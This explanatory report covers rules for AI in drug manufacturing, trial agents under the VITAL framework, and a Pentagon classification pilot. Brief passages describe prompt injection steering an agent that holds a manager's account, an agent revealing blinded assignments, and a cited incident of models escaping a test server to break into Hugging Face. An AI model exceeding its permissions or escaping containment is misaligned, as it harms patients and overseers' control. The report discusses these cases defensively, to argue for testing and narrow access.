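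Testing alone can't show that a batch is good, because most laboratory tests destroy the tablet, so only a sample can be tested. Suppose 1,000 tablets in a batch of one million contain too much of the drug. A laboratory that tests 30 tablets has about a 3% chance of finding any of them (1 − 0.999³⁰). Companies therefore also need records that prove staff weighed the right ingredients, mixed them for long enough and dried them at the right temperature. Because a false record can hide a dangerous batch, GMP rules protect both the medicine and the accuracy and completeness of the records, which is called data integrity.

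While a batch of tablets is still in the warehouse, the company can retest it or destroy it. This costs money, and patients may have to wait if the medicine is scarce. After release, the tablets reach wholesalers, pharmacies and homes within weeks. A recall can then recover only unused tablets, and only from people who hear about it.

### The signatures on a batch

Regulators required human approval just before a medicine's release long before anyone considered using AI. In the European Union, a Qualified Person, who must have a specified scientific education and practical experience, certifies that the factory made and checked each batch according to good manufacturing practice (GMP) and the medicine's marketing authorisation. Annex 16 of the EU's GMP guide explains the procedure. PIC/S, an international network of medicines inspectorates, at first left this annex out of its own guide as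 too specific to the EU, but has since added it, as *Revision of the PIC/S GMP Guide* reports.

The Qualified Person relies on records and colleagues' confirmations rather than watching the tablets being made. Much of this work happens on computers, which fall under Annex 11 of the guide. If a company records the certification electronically, Annex 11 requires the software to let only Qualified Persons certify a batch, and to record which of them did so.

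American law gives the equivalent job to a department, the quality control unit. It approves or rejects each batch and every procedure and specification that could affect a drug's quality. One person prepares and signs the master production record, which contains the recipe and instructions for a product, and a second person independently checks and signs it. Companies have applied the American rules since the 1970s, first on paper and then on computers, according to DLA Piper's *FDA Warning Letter highlights risks of using AI in drug manufacturing* (2026).

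A separate American regulation on electronic records, Part 11, requires an audit trail that shows who created, changed or deleted an entry and when. An electronic signature must belong to one individual and show that person's name, the time, and what the signature means, such as review or approval. An agent can't have its own signature under these rules, and an agent that used a manager's login to approve a batch would defeat the purpose of the rules.

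A person therefore approves every batch on both sides of the Atlantic. The signature shows who approved it, but not how carefully they read the records. If an AI agent wrote those records, the signer may be relying on the agent's account of what happened in the factory.

### What the European draft allows

In July 2025 the inspectors' working group of the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and PIC/S published a draft of *Annex 22*, the first GMP rules written for AI. The six-page draft supplements Annex 11. The annexes help companies and inspectors interpret GMP, while the binding duties come from EU legislation, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. Annex 22 would also affect factories outside Europe that export there, because they have to meet EU GMP.

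The draft applies to "critical" uses of AI, meaning those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It allows only static, deterministic machine-learning models for these uses. A static model doesn't learn from new data while in use, and a deterministic one always gives the same output for the same input. Other models should not be used for critical purposes, and the draft explicitly excludes generative AI and large language models.

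Companies may use generative AI for non-critical work if qualified, trained staff are responsible for making sure its outputs suit their purpose. The draft calls this a human-in-the-loop, but it is looser than requiring a person to approve each output before it takes effect, because a manager who reads one in twenty of an agent's outputs could plausibly claim to be responsible for all of them.

The exclusion is based on what a test can prove. A fixed, deterministic model that classifies a photograph correctly today will classify the same photograph correctly next year. This does not show that it will classify new photographs correctly, and any mistake it makes on a photograph will recur every time. Engineers can make a frozen language model nearly deterministic by having it always pick the most likely next word, but the draft would still exclude it.

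The word "agent" doesn't appear in the draft rule. Drapeau (2026) concludes in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* that inspectors would have to classify an agent by its properties. An agent built on a language model is generative, and one that can take different routes through the same task is probabilistic. Either property would keep an agent out of critical work.

### A camera that rejects tablets

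The draft was written for AI such as fixed image classifiers. On a production line, for example, a camera could photograph each tablet and a classifier could decide whether to accept or reject it. This use is critical because a broken or wrong tablet that is accepted will go to a patient.

Before testing starts, an expert in the process has to approve a description of the classifier's intended use, similar to the context of use for a medical agent. The description might name the product, the line and the lighting, and list both common and rare defects. The expert also sets the classifier's minimum scores, which should at least match the performance of the process it replaces. If human inspectors do the job now, the factory has to know what share of cracked tablets they catch, but Drapeau says most organisations have never taken this kind of measurement.

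The choice of score matters. Suppose a batch of one million tablets includes 1,000 defective ones. A classifier that catches 99% of defects and wrongly rejects 0.5% of good tablets would have these results:

| | Rejected | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Defective tablets | 990 | 10 |
| Good tablets | 4,995 | 994,005 |

The model's overall accuracy is 99.5%, but a classifier that accepted every tablet would score 99.9%. ARPA-H's accuracy target for its supervisor has the same problem. The draft suggests several measures besides accuracy, including the share of defective tablets the model catches and the share of good tablets it accepts.

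The test also has to be large enough, both overall and for each subgroup, such as each type of defect. To show with 95% confidence that the classifier catches at least 99% of cracked tablets, the factory would need to test 299 of them without a miss (0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05). It would need another 299 each for stains and chips. If a defect occurs once in 100,000 tablets, finding 299 examples would mean checking about 30 million tablets. The draft discourages using images made by generative AI to make up the shortfall. Staff could damage tablets by hand, but they would have to justify treating those as representative of real defects.

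The test images may not be used to develop the model, and in general neither may the physical tablets they show. People who have seen the test data should not help to train the model. If a company is too small to separate the two jobs, anyone who has seen the data must work alongside a colleague who hasn't.

Where possible, the test must also record which features led to each decision. For images, this could be a heat map highlighting the parts of the picture that influenced the result. It might show, for example, that the model was reacting to a shadow on the conveyor belt that happened to appear in most photographs of cracked tablets. A person has to review these features before approving the test results. The draft requires this during testing, but not for each tablet in a production batch.

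The system should log the model's confidence in each test result. The factory also needs a suitable confidence threshold, and should consider having the model mark very uncertain cases as "undecided". For a tablet, the machine can treat "undecided" as "reject", because throwing away a good tablet costs almost nothing.

Once the classifier is in use, the factory monitors its performance and checks whether incoming images still resemble the test images. If a lamp dims or the tablets get a new coating, someone has to decide whether to test the model again, and justify any decision not to.

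### When a person makes up for less testing

A company can test a model less if a human operator makes the final decision using the model's advice. The company must then include the operator's responsibility in the description of intended use, monitor the operator's training and consistency as it would for any other manual process, and keep records of the reviews. A person may have to check every output, depending on how critical the process is and how well the company tested the model.

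This option is hardly practical on the tablet line, where a person who spent two seconds on each photograph would need about 556 hours to review one batch. It suits decisions that come up a few times a day, such as how to classify a reported fault. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, compliance consultant Sachin Bhandari describes the arrangement as a trade. He considers monitoring the reviewer the harder half of it, because most teams have more practice at testing software than at showing that a person reviews consistently.

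Drapeau suggests testing reviewers under realistic time pressure to see whether they can spot an invented reference, a changed fact or a claim about causes that the evidence doesn't support, and tell when the model has gone beyond its intended use. A certificate from a course on AI risks doesn't show that they can. He also proposes that a reviewer's qualification should apply only to one system, one version and one task, so that a significant update from the software vendor would require a new assessment. Given how often clinicians accepted wrong diagnoses from an AI, it seems factories should require at least a test like this.

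### An agent that drafts a deviation report

A deviation is a departure from an approved procedure or limit. Suppose a dryer that should stay below 60°C runs at 68°C for 25 minutes. Staff have to record what happened, judge how serious it was, look for the cause, and decide what it means for the batch. An agent built on a language model could collect the temperature log, search old reports for similar faults, and draft the new report. A human investigator would edit the report, and the quality unit would approve it.

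Whether the draft annex permits this depends on whether the task is critical. The company could argue that it isn't, because the agent only writes text and two people check it before anyone decides about the batch. An inspector could reply that a deviation report is an official record, so a wrong temperature in it is a failure of data integrity. The annex doesn't settle the matter, but its definition suggests that some parts of the job are critical and others aren't.

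| Part of the job | What a mistake could do | Is it critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Find and summarise earlier deviations | The investigator overlooks a recurring fault | Probably not, if the investigator can also search |
| Describe what happened | A false figure enters the official record | Arguable |
| Propose a cause | The company repairs the wrong thing and the fault returns | Arguable, and closer to yes |
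| Classify the risk | A doubtful batch gets too little investigation | Probably |
| Decide whether to release the batch | Patients receive a bad medicine | Yes |

Drapeau similarly treats finding and summarising related deviations for a human investigator as a much more modest task than working out the probable cause, even with the same model and records.

The boundary between direct and indirect influence is hard to apply because a person signs off every batch. If a later signature were enough to make an AI's contribution indirect, nothing an agent drafted would ever be critical. But if any influence on a record counted as direct, even correcting the spelling in a batch record would be critical. A more useful test is whether the reviewer would discover an error from a source other than the agent's draft. An investigator who opens the dryer's own temperature log has such a source, but one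 who only checks that the draft reads well does not. Ordinary software could also compare every number in the draft with the log.

Reviewers who check each report carefully can still miss a pattern across reports. Bhandari advised a drug company whose AI tool classified deviations and proposed corrective actions. The quality team approved each classification, and each one looked reasonable. When the company compared several months of results by site, it found that the tool had never rated a deviation at one site as high risk, although some should have been. The developers had trained the tool on data from a factory that made sterile products, but this site did packaging. When a report lacked words the tool had learned from that data, such as "sterile", the tool rated the deviation as low or medium risk.

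A reviewer looking at one report could not have caught this. If 10% of deviations at a typical site are high risk, one medium rating is no cause for suspicion, but the chance of 40 deviations in a row without a high rating is only 1.5% (0.9⁴⁰). The quality team needed a monthly count of ratings by site as well as a reviewer for each report. The company now requires a formal assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site whose data it wasn't trained on.

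A cautious company could let the agent read logs and old reports and write its draft in a separate area, but not submit, classify or close anything. The investigator would choose the risk class before seeing any suggestion. The company would keep most of the time saved on searching and writing, and people who had looked at the evidence would make the decisions that affect the batch.

### Whether risk or technology should decide

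The consultation on the draft ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments, according to EMA (2026). Citing a conference talk by an EMA official, Paris (2026) reports in *European GMP Regulations* that many respondents objected to a general ban on particular technologies. They wanted the rules to depend on what the AI does, how serious the consequences of a mistake could be, and what controls are in place.

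The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering set out the argument in detail in its submission, ISPE (2025). It says that dividing uses into critical and non-critical oversimplifies risk, and cites international guidance that sorts models into three levels of impact on product quality. It also complains that the draft never defines "direct impact", which could make companies so cautious that they avoid useful tools. ISPE would allow learning models, probabilistic models and language models in critical uses after rigorous evaluation. It would let monitoring software pick out unusual results for experts instead of having a person check every output. The society's members work in the industry and would benefit from looser rules, but the deviation example supports its complaint about the definition.

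Drapeau makes the best case for the exclusion, although he doesn't think the exclusion matters much. He points out that language models have trouble meeting four of the draft's requirements.

- A company can't show that its test cases are new to the model, because it doesn't know what the developer used for training.
- A language model's explanation of its answer is more generated text, and may not describe how it reached the answer.
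- The probability that a model gives to its words doesn't measure whether they are true, so the model may not know when to say "undecided".
- A vendor that hosts the model can change it without the manufacturer noticing.

Some of these problems are less serious than others. A company can run an open model on its own computers and freeze it, as Qiu and colleagues suggest for hospitals. It can then test the model on deviations that happened after the developer finished training it, which can't have been in the training data. The draft mentions collecting test data after training as one way to keep that data independent. With a vendor's model, the company would need fresh cases after every major update, which is expensive but possible.

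Explanation and confidence are harder to fix. Qiu and colleagues' evidence score worked for some groups of patients but not others, and nothing comparable exists for deviation reports. This suggests a middle position in which the rule depends on risk, and risk includes how poorly a company can measure the model's mistakes. A language model that copies temperatures into a report is low-risk because software can compare every figure with the log. The risk is high when a model judges whether a batch is safe, because nobody can check the judgment without repeating the work. The draft's rule about technology is a crude substitute for this distinction, though much easier for an inspector to enforce.

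People are variable too, as Drapeau notes, and GMP has always relied on them. To manage that variability, it requires companies to train people, define their duties, monitor their work and make a named person accountable. A company can do the first three with an AI, at least roughly, but it can't make the AI accountable.

### The workshop and the draft's status

EMA responded to the objections by holding a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. Experts presented their views in an open session on the first day, and the drafting group reviewed them in private on the second. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs EMA's inspectors' group, told O'Connell (2026), in *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafting group had to decide whether to base the rule on a model's impact and the available controls instead of on whether the model is deterministic.

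EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* lists the questions, which concerned "guardrails", or controls around a model to prevent or catch its mistakes. EMA asked how reliably guardrails stop invented data, what human oversight is still necessary with them in place, and what evidence would prove that they work. It also asked whether any critical decisions exist for which no combination of guardrails and oversight would be enough. That question is probably the most important, because part of the exclusion would remain even under a risk-based rule if the answer were yes.

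EMA had invited academics and other regulators, but its *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026) lists representatives of industry bodies as leads on all six topics. These representatives know the factories best, and they also represent companies that had asked for permission to use language models in critical work. The drafting group would be wise to ask for measurements of how often guardrails fail, not just descriptions of the guardrails.

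In February 2026, before the workshop, EMA expected to publish the final Annex 22 by the end of the year. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets the last quarter of 2026 as the target for sending a final text to the European Commission, which has to publish it. The annex was still a consultation draft on 4 November, and the news page of PIC/S (2024) had not listed it as adopted by 12 November. The inspectors' last scheduled meeting of the year was on 25 and 26 November.

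As of early December 2026, the draft is not in force, and regulators may still soften its proposed exclusion of generative AI. Factories that use AI have to follow the existing Annex 11, which was last substantially revised in 2011, before machine learning was a consideration, as European Pharmaceutical Review notes. Regulators plan to finish a new Annex 11 alongside Annex 22. The draft of the new Annex 11 drew about 2,900 comments, which could delay both.

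### The FDA's warning to Purolea

American regulators have already acted against a company for relying on AI to meet its GMP duties. On 2 April 2026 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sent a warning letter, *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026), to a small manufacturer in Livonia, Michigan. The company made homeopathic products, including ones for shingles and genital herpes. Its owner told inspectors that she had used AI agents to write drug specifications, procedures and master production records that would comply with FDA rules.

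The FDA objected to the company's failure to review the documents for accuracy and compliance, not to its use of AI as such. This failure broke the rule that the quality unit must approve procedures and specifications. If the company resumes production and uses AI for this work, an authorised human in the quality unit must review and clear anything an agent produces or recommends. *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes a lawyer who said the letter doesn't mean the agency opposes AI.

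Unlike the European draft, the FDA's condition applies to every output, whatever the technology. It allows an agent to write a specification if a person properly reviews it. Under the European draft, a language model probably shouldn't write one at all, because a specification determines which batches pass.

The letter is weak evidence about what AI does to a well-run factory. Inspectors found insects and filth, and the company had released products without testing them for harmful microbes. Its quality unit had not made sure that anyone reviewed batch records before release. AI made a bad system worse, but a careful manufacturer wouldn't have had most of these problems. The letter is more useful as a sign of what inspectors will look for. According to Morgan Lewis' *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026), the FDA's earlier warning letters about AI concerned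 whether an AI product was itself a medical device.

The company had stopped production by the time the FDA wrote, but its unexpired products were still on sale and in people's homes. The FDA asked how the company would verify that those products met their specifications, and told it to be ready to notify customers and recall the products.

One exchange in the letter shows a limit of reviewing what an agent writes. The company had sold its products without process validation, documented proof that a manufacturing process reliably gives the intended result. When inspectors pointed this out, the owner replied that she hadn't known of the requirement because the AI agent had never told her. She could have read every document the agent produced and still missed the gap, since nothing in them was necessarily wrong. To find it, a reviewer would have needed to start from the regulations and check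 which documents were missing.

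## Validating agents that help to run clinical trials

Companies have to test a medicine on people in clinical trials before they can sell it. The company responsible for a trial is called the sponsor, and the hospitals and clinics that recruit and treat the participants are called sites. Sponsors have begun to build AI agents that help choose sites and analyse medical records, and agents could also help when a trial recruits too slowly. A bad decision in this work can harm participants. It can also make the trial's results unreliable, which may later affect everyone who takes the medicine.

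A sponsor has to decide how thoroughly to test each agent and which of its actions need approval. *VITAL* (Burugupalli, Matos-Filipe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for making both decisions. The name stands for Validation by Intended use, Traceability, Autonomy and Lifecycle evidence.

### Who made VITAL, and from what

Twelve of the 13 authors list addresses at AstraZeneca, a drug maker; IQVIA, which runs trials for drug makers; or NVIDIA, which makes AI chips. The other is at the University of California, Irvine. AstraZeneca paid for the work, and all three companies would benefit if regulators accepted a method that brought agents into use faster. The paper's statement of competing interests mentions only that two authors work for AstraZeneca through a contractor.

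The researchers reviewed 113 sources, mapped seven groups of regulations and standards, and interviewed 18 experts for 30 to 45 minutes each. Confidentiality agreements keep the transcripts private, so outsiders can't check how well the conclusions fit them. Of the 113 sources, 98 dealt with models that drift or keep learning, but only five dealt with limits on autonomy and approval steps. VITAL's advice on approvals is therefore probably based more on the interviews and the researchers' judgement than on published evidence.

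Burugupalli and colleagues then applied VITAL to four workflows. Two are real AstraZeneca systems, one for analysing how widespread diseases are and how doctors treat them, and the other for choosing trial sites. The other two workflows, for rescuing slow recruitment and comparing trial designs, are illustrative examples. For each workflow, the researchers worked out what VITAL would require but did not measure whether meeting those requirements makes an agent safer.

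### Four layers and a risk score

In the first layer, the company describes the agent's context of use, including prohibited actions and the points where it must escalate, and scores its risk. In the second, it sets up basic controls, such as a list of approved data sources and the narrowest tool permissions that will do the job. In the third, it tests how the agent behaves. In the fourth, it documents the evidence in proportion to the risk, including a short record of the decision to approve the agent. The record lists the claims the decision depends on, any failed tests or dissent, and the changes that would reopen the decision.

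The tests cover the agent's intermediate steps as well as its final answer. Suppose a site-selection agent reads the trial's requirements correctly and finds the right figures on past recruitment, but then loses the data on which sites are already full. The final ranking looks sensible but is wrong, even though each part worked correctly. Mirto and colleagues also conclude that failures often arise from how an agent's parts work together.

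The risk score starts from a ladder with ten levels of autonomy. These six show its range:

| Level | What the agent does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retrieves information | Searches the protocol, the document that sets out how to run the trial |
| 4 | Applies fixed rules | Classifies how feasible a trial is, using set thresholds |
| 6 | Makes recommendations that take account of context | Ranks sites, or proposes ways to rescue recruitment |
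| 7 | Carries out types of action that people approved in advance | Sends follow-up messages to sites |
| 8 | Plans and carries out steps towards a goal | Works through problems found at sites until they are closed |
| 10 | Changes its own decision rules over time | Updates its own method of scoring feasibility |

The company multiplies the level by three other numbers:

risk = level × reversibility × transparency × patient impact

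Reversibility and transparency each count as 1, 1.25 or 1.5, with higher numbers for actions that are harder to undo or understand. Patient impact can also be 3, for direct patient care or safety-critical actions. A score below 5 is low, 5 to 10 is moderate, 10 to 20 is high, 20 to 35 is very high, and above 35 is critical.

Minimum risk categories keep the formula from underrating agents that affect patients. An agent that only retrieves information for direct patient care would score 1 × 3 = 3, which is low, but the minimum puts it in the very high category. Any agent that affects who may join a trial is at least high-risk.

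The formula has no term for the agent's error rate, which a company learns in the third layer, after the score has determined how much testing to do. That order makes sense for a new agent, but it means the score reflects the potential consequences of an error more than its likelihood.

### Human review is a control that needs testing

Burugupalli and colleagues score an agent before counting any controls, including human review. If a company could count a promised reviewer's sign-off from the start, an agent that designs trials might look almost as safe as one that searches documents. The company would then test the agent less because of a safeguard that nobody had tested.

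Human review can fail because of automation bias, heavy workloads, incomplete information or a badly placed approval step, so the company has to test it too. For example, it could give reviewers 40 recommendations, plant serious faults in ten of them, and count how many the reviewers catch. It also has to check that people can still pause or stop the agent late in a long task. The company can then take review into account when it estimates the remaining risk, but the original score still determines the amount of testing.

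A drawback is that a sponsor with an excellent review process has to test its agent as much as one with a poor process, so it gets no credit in the score for the extra effort. That seems acceptable until companies routinely measure how well their reviewers perform, because doctors and software testers did badly at catching an AI's mistakes in several experiments.

### What the agent could do if a control failed

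Burugupalli and colleagues base an agent's risk level on its effective autonomy, which covers every action it could plausibly perform through its tools, credentials, network connections and links to other agents if a control failed or an attacker took it over. Its nominal autonomy covers only the actions that its planned workflow permits.

Suppose a sponsor's IT department gives a recruitment agent a trial manager's account. The agent is supposed to read recruitment figures and write a report, but the account can also be used to email every site and change which sites are listed as open. A hostile instruction in a document the agent reads could cause the agent to misuse this access.

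Read access can be dangerous too. In a blinded trial, participants and the staff who deal with them don't know who is receiving the new drug, so their expectations can't affect the results. An agent that can see the treatment assignments could reveal them in a message to staff at a site, and that disclosure can't be undone. A recruitment agent doesn't need the assignments, so its account shouldn't have access to them.

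Burugupalli and colleagues cite a much more serious incident from OpenAI's tests of its models' hacking abilities. The models exploited an unknown flaw in an internal server, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Agents that forecast recruitment are unlikely to attempt anything similar, but the incident shows why a company should test a barrier rather than assume it works.

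The definition is hard to apply because tool permissions help to determine effective autonomy, which sets the starting score, but are also among the controls that the score is supposed to ignore. An agent with no password for the email system clearly can't send emails, while one that has the password but is told not to use it could. Two assessors could reasonably choose different levels for cases in between, such as an agent whose write access an administrator has switched off.

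### When to ask for approval

A reviewer who approves too early doesn't know what they are approving. For example, a manager might agree to a plan to "contact underperforming sites" before the agent has chosen the sites or written the messages. A reviewer who checks only at the end may be unable to see an earlier mistake, such as the missing data on full sites. Burugupalli and colleagues consider oversight effective only if the reviewer has enough information, authority and time to prevent harm.

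With AstraZeneca's disease-analysis agent, for example, people approve the research question, then the definition of which patients to include, then the analysis plan, and finally the report. If the agent has left out patients who take a common drug, an epidemiologist can notice this in the definition before it distorts the later figures. Someone who saw only the final report would find the error harder to spot, because the figures could still look plausible.

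Four approvals are manageable for an analysis that takes days, but would be far too many for each of the hundreds of routine messages a level 7 agent might send. For those messages, it makes more sense to approve the template and recipient list once.

### Rescuing a trial that recruits too slowly

Burugupalli and colleagues only outline their recruitment agent, so a hypothetical trial helps show how it would work. The trial needs 600 participants in 20 months from 60 sites. The sponsor expected the sites to screen a total of 60 people a month and half to qualify, giving 30 new participants a month. After eight months the trial has 144 participants instead of 240.

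The agent reads when each site opened, how many people it has screened and enrolled, why people failed screening, how much capacity it has, and which rival trials are recruiting. It forecasts that, at the current rate of 18 participants a month, recruitment will finish in month 33, more than a year late. It then looks for the cause and finds that the sites are screening as many people as planned, but only 30% qualify, and most of the extra failures are due to a limit on kidney function.

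An agent could easily get this step wrong. One example from the interviews is an agent that notices slow recruitment but attributes it to the sites when the cause is the eligibility criteria. That could happen here if 20 of the 60 sites were late in reporting why people failed screening.

The agent then recommends what to do. The sponsor might consider these options:

| Option | Likely end of recruitment | Who has to agree | Can the sponsor undo it? |
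|---|---|---|---|
| Open 20 more sites | Month 27, plus the time to open them | The sponsor and whoever must approve each site | Partly, since it can close them but not recover the cost |
| Advertise more widely | Uncertain | The sponsor and an ethics committee | Mostly, by withdrawing the advertisement |
| Relax the kidney limit | Month 23 | The sponsor, an ethics committee and usually a regulator | Not for participants who have already taken the drug |

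EMA's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026) sets out the international standard for trials, including the ethics committee's role. The committee is independent of the sponsor and protects participants. It reviews recruitment advertisements and must approve protocol changes before they take effect, except those that remove an immediate hazard or are purely administrative.

Relaxing the limit may be the wrong choice, even though it looks best in the table. If the kidneys clear the drug, the limit protects people who could otherwise build up a dangerous amount of it. The sponsor's doctor has to check why the limit is there, and its statistician has to consider whether results from participants enrolled before and after the change can be combined. They should also open the screening records themselves and call the sites with missing reports. Relaxing the criteria isn't among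 the interventions that Burugupalli and colleagues list for their agent, so an agent that found this cause would presumably escalate it.

VITAL requires human approval before any intervention. In this case, separate approvals for the diagnosis and the action would be better. If the team reviews only a proposal to open 20 sites, it may discuss which cities to choose without asking whether the sites were the problem.

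If participants with weak kidneys later fall ill, an investigator will need to reconstruct how the change came about. VITAL's logging requirements would produce roughly this record:

| Stage | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Request | Who started the task, its objective, the agent's instructions, and the versions of the model and agent |
| Evidence | Every source the agent read, the date of the data, and the 20 sites with missing reports |
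| Steps | The agent's plans, each tool call with its inputs and result, and any errors or retries |
| Recommendation | The options, the forecast for each, and the uncertainty |
| Human decision | Who reviewed it, what they saw, and what they changed or rejected |
| Effect | The new protocol, the committee's approval, and the date the change took effect at each site |

The tool calls are the most reliable part of the agent's own record because ordinary software can log them as they happen, whereas the agent writes the plans itself.

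To test the agent, the company can give it the first eight months of data from a finished trial and compare its forecast with what happened next. The company can also withhold some reports or add a sudden drop in screening to see whether the agent detects the change. But old data can't fully test the agent's recommendations, because nobody knows how the finished trial would have gone if the sponsor had chosen differently. The company has to rely on experts to judge the recommendations.

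The agent's risk score is 6 × 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 = 11.7, or high. An assessor who considered its recommendations easy to reverse would get 9.4, or moderate, and could ask for less evidence. Raising the agent's level has little effect on its risk category, which is a serious weakness in a method meant to match testing to autonomy. With the same multipliers, even a level 10 agent scores 19.5, which is still high. An agent that could open sites by itself might therefore need no more evidence than one that only writes recommendations. If the assessor put it at level 8 and rated its actions difficult to reverse, its score would be 18.8, still in the high category.

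### What regulators ask for

The most detailed American advice is the FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (January 2025). It covers AI that produces evidence about whether a drug is safe, effective and well made. A company defines the question, the AI's context of use and the risk, then writes a test plan, carries it out, documents the results and decides whether the AI is good enough. The FDA issued the guidance as a draft, and even a final version would not be binding.

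The FDA's measure of risk combines the AI's influence on a decision with the consequences of a wrong one. In one of its examples, a drug has a life-threatening side effect, and an AI alone decides which participants can go home after a dose and which must stay for 24 hours of monitoring. Both the AI's influence and the consequences of a mistake are high. In another example, an AI checks how full each vial of a medicine is. A mistake could be serious, but staff also measure a sample from each batch, so the AI has less influence and the risk is medium.

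VITAL would not let such a safeguard lower the starting score. The FDA's approach works well for the vials because a physical measurement doesn't depend on the AI, but it would work badly if a company claimed that a manager's approval reduced an agent's influence when the manager had read only the agent's summary. The draft partly guards against this by asking companies to evaluate how well the human and the AI perform together when a person is in the loop.

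The draft may not cover a recruitment agent. It excludes uses such as internal workflows and resource allocation, unless they affect patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. Deciding which sites get extra staff may count as resource allocation, but it can also change who joins a trial halfway through, which can affect the results. The FDA encourages companies that are unsure to ask early.

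In January 2026 the FDA and EMA jointly published ten short principles, which appear in EMA's *Guiding principles of good AI practice in drug development* (2026). They call for a clear context of use, testing in proportion to risk, and assessment of the complete system, including how people and the AI interact. McGuireWoods' *FDA and EMA Provide Guiding Principles for AI in Drug Development* notes that they are not formal guidance for industry.

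ICH E6(R3) has more practical force because it governs how sponsors run trials. Galio (2026) reports in *ICH E6(R3) Unpacked* that the guideline's main text took effect in the EU in July 2025 and that the FDA issued it as final guidance that September. Under the guideline, sponsors remain responsible for work they transfer to contractors. They must validate their computer systems according to risk, and those systems must log workflow steps as well as changes to data. Sponsors must also match each user's access to their duties and remove access that is no longer needed.

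None of the three documents excludes language models from important work, as Europe's draft rule for factories would. They leave these gaps for agents:

| Document | What the agent's tools may do | Where a person must approve |
|---|---|---|
| FDA draft | No specific rules, and cybersecurity is outside its scope | No specific rules, though companies should test the human and AI together |
| Joint principles | No specific rules | No specific rules, though assessments should cover human-AI interactions |
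| ICH E6(R3) | Permissions must match a user's duties | An ethics committee approves protocol changes, but nothing covers the agent's earlier steps |

The rule on duties comes closest to limiting an agent's tools, but it is written for human users. Under the standard, access controls should make each action traceable to an individual. If an agent works through a manager's account, the log will attribute actions to the manager that the manager may never have seen. It would be better to give the agent a separate account with narrow permissions and a named person responsible for it. The standard already allows a sponsor to attribute a data correction to a computer system, so this wouldn't be a large step.

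A sponsor could enforce the approval rule with a software gate, like those proposed for prescriptions, that blocks a protocol change until it receives the committee's signed approval. But the rule doesn't determine whether an agent may email sites or move staff between them without anyone's approval.

Burugupalli and colleagues want regulators to define when an AI system counts as an agent, set minimum evidence for high-risk uses, and divide responsibility between sponsors and technology suppliers. These requests are sensible, though the companies would gain an advantage if the minimum evidence resembled their own framework. The FDA may take a while to respond. In July, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that high-level turnover had made the pace of the agency's AI strategy uncertain. RAPS's *FDA asked to clarify AI pilot objectives for early-phase clinical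 trials* reports that industry and academic groups have also asked the agency to clarify the aims of a proposed pilot on AI in early trials and to set specific measures for it.

### What evidence would show that VITAL works

Burugupalli and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the numbers in their formula for illustration. When they moved the multipliers closer together, three of the four agents fell by one category. The site-selection agent always had the lowest score and the trial-design agent the highest, but the category determines how much evidence an agent needs.

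A planned evaluation of VITAL would cover three to five agents at AstraZeneca and IQVIA over 12 to 18 months. It may measure whether independent assessors put the same agent in the same category, how long validation takes compared with current practice, and the share of pre-specified failures that the tests detect.

Five agents are too few to show that assessors agree. If two assessors agreed on the category of all five, their true rate of agreement could still be as low as about 55% (0.55⁵ ≈ 0.05). Assessors need only a detailed written description to score an agent, so the researchers could easily have them score 60 descriptions. Agreement on all 60 would put the true rate above 95%. The descriptions should include many borderline cases, because assessors will readily agree if nearly every agent is obviously high-risk.

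Assessors could also agree on the wrong category, so a test needs to show that the method finds real problems. People outside the validation team could plant faults in working agents, such as stale data, a lost message between two parts or an unnecessary permission. One team would then look for the faults using VITAL, and another using the company's usual method. The current plan compares how long the two methods take but not how many faults they find, so VITAL could be faster without finding any more faults. Some of the assessors should come from outside the companies that developed VITAL.

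Burugupalli and colleagues suggest another good test, in which assessors score an agent before and after a change without knowing whether the change should affect the risk. A new report layout should make no difference, while permission to open sites should lead to more testing. Based on the published numbers, the recruitment agent would probably fail this test, because its category would stay the same even after it gained the power to act.

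## Pentagon programmes for AI that classifies information and writes software

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is preparing to test an AI system that helps decide which information is secret. If such a system wrongly releases a military secret, people can die. The department has also set rules for code that AI writes. Both measures date from autumn 2026.

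### The classification pilot

On 5 October Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification, to begin within six months. According to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*, Feinberg argued in a memo that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications, which trap useful data in separate systems and slow innovation. He added that they delay the release of important information and so erode public trust. However, the department has also proposed a law that would let the defence secretary withhold a wide range of sensitive but unclassified records, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (2026).

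The volume of material is a more practical reason. The Air Force told companies in August that hundreds of officials classify information with outdated software, that error rates are high, and that the department has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages. At two minutes a page, clearing the backlog would take about 2,300 people a full year. In a notice on BidNet Direct, a website that lists government contracts, the Army warns that digital records will also exceed what human reviewers can handle.

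The trial will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI-aided tools from the Air Force. It is unclear how much of ACME already works. On 28 August, the Air Force was still asking companies to show that they had suitable technology, according to IC News' *Air Force posts ACME RFI*. Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026) reported on 24 November that the department was introducing the system.

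Classification involves two kinds of decision. In original classification, an official decides that a type of information, such as the range of a radar, is secret, and usually records the decision in a classification guide. Other staff then apply the guide to individual documents, which is called derivative classification. An AI tool could search the guides for contradictions, suggest a marking for each paragraph of a new document, or recommend old pages for release. AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process* reports that Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, wants language models to transform the guides.

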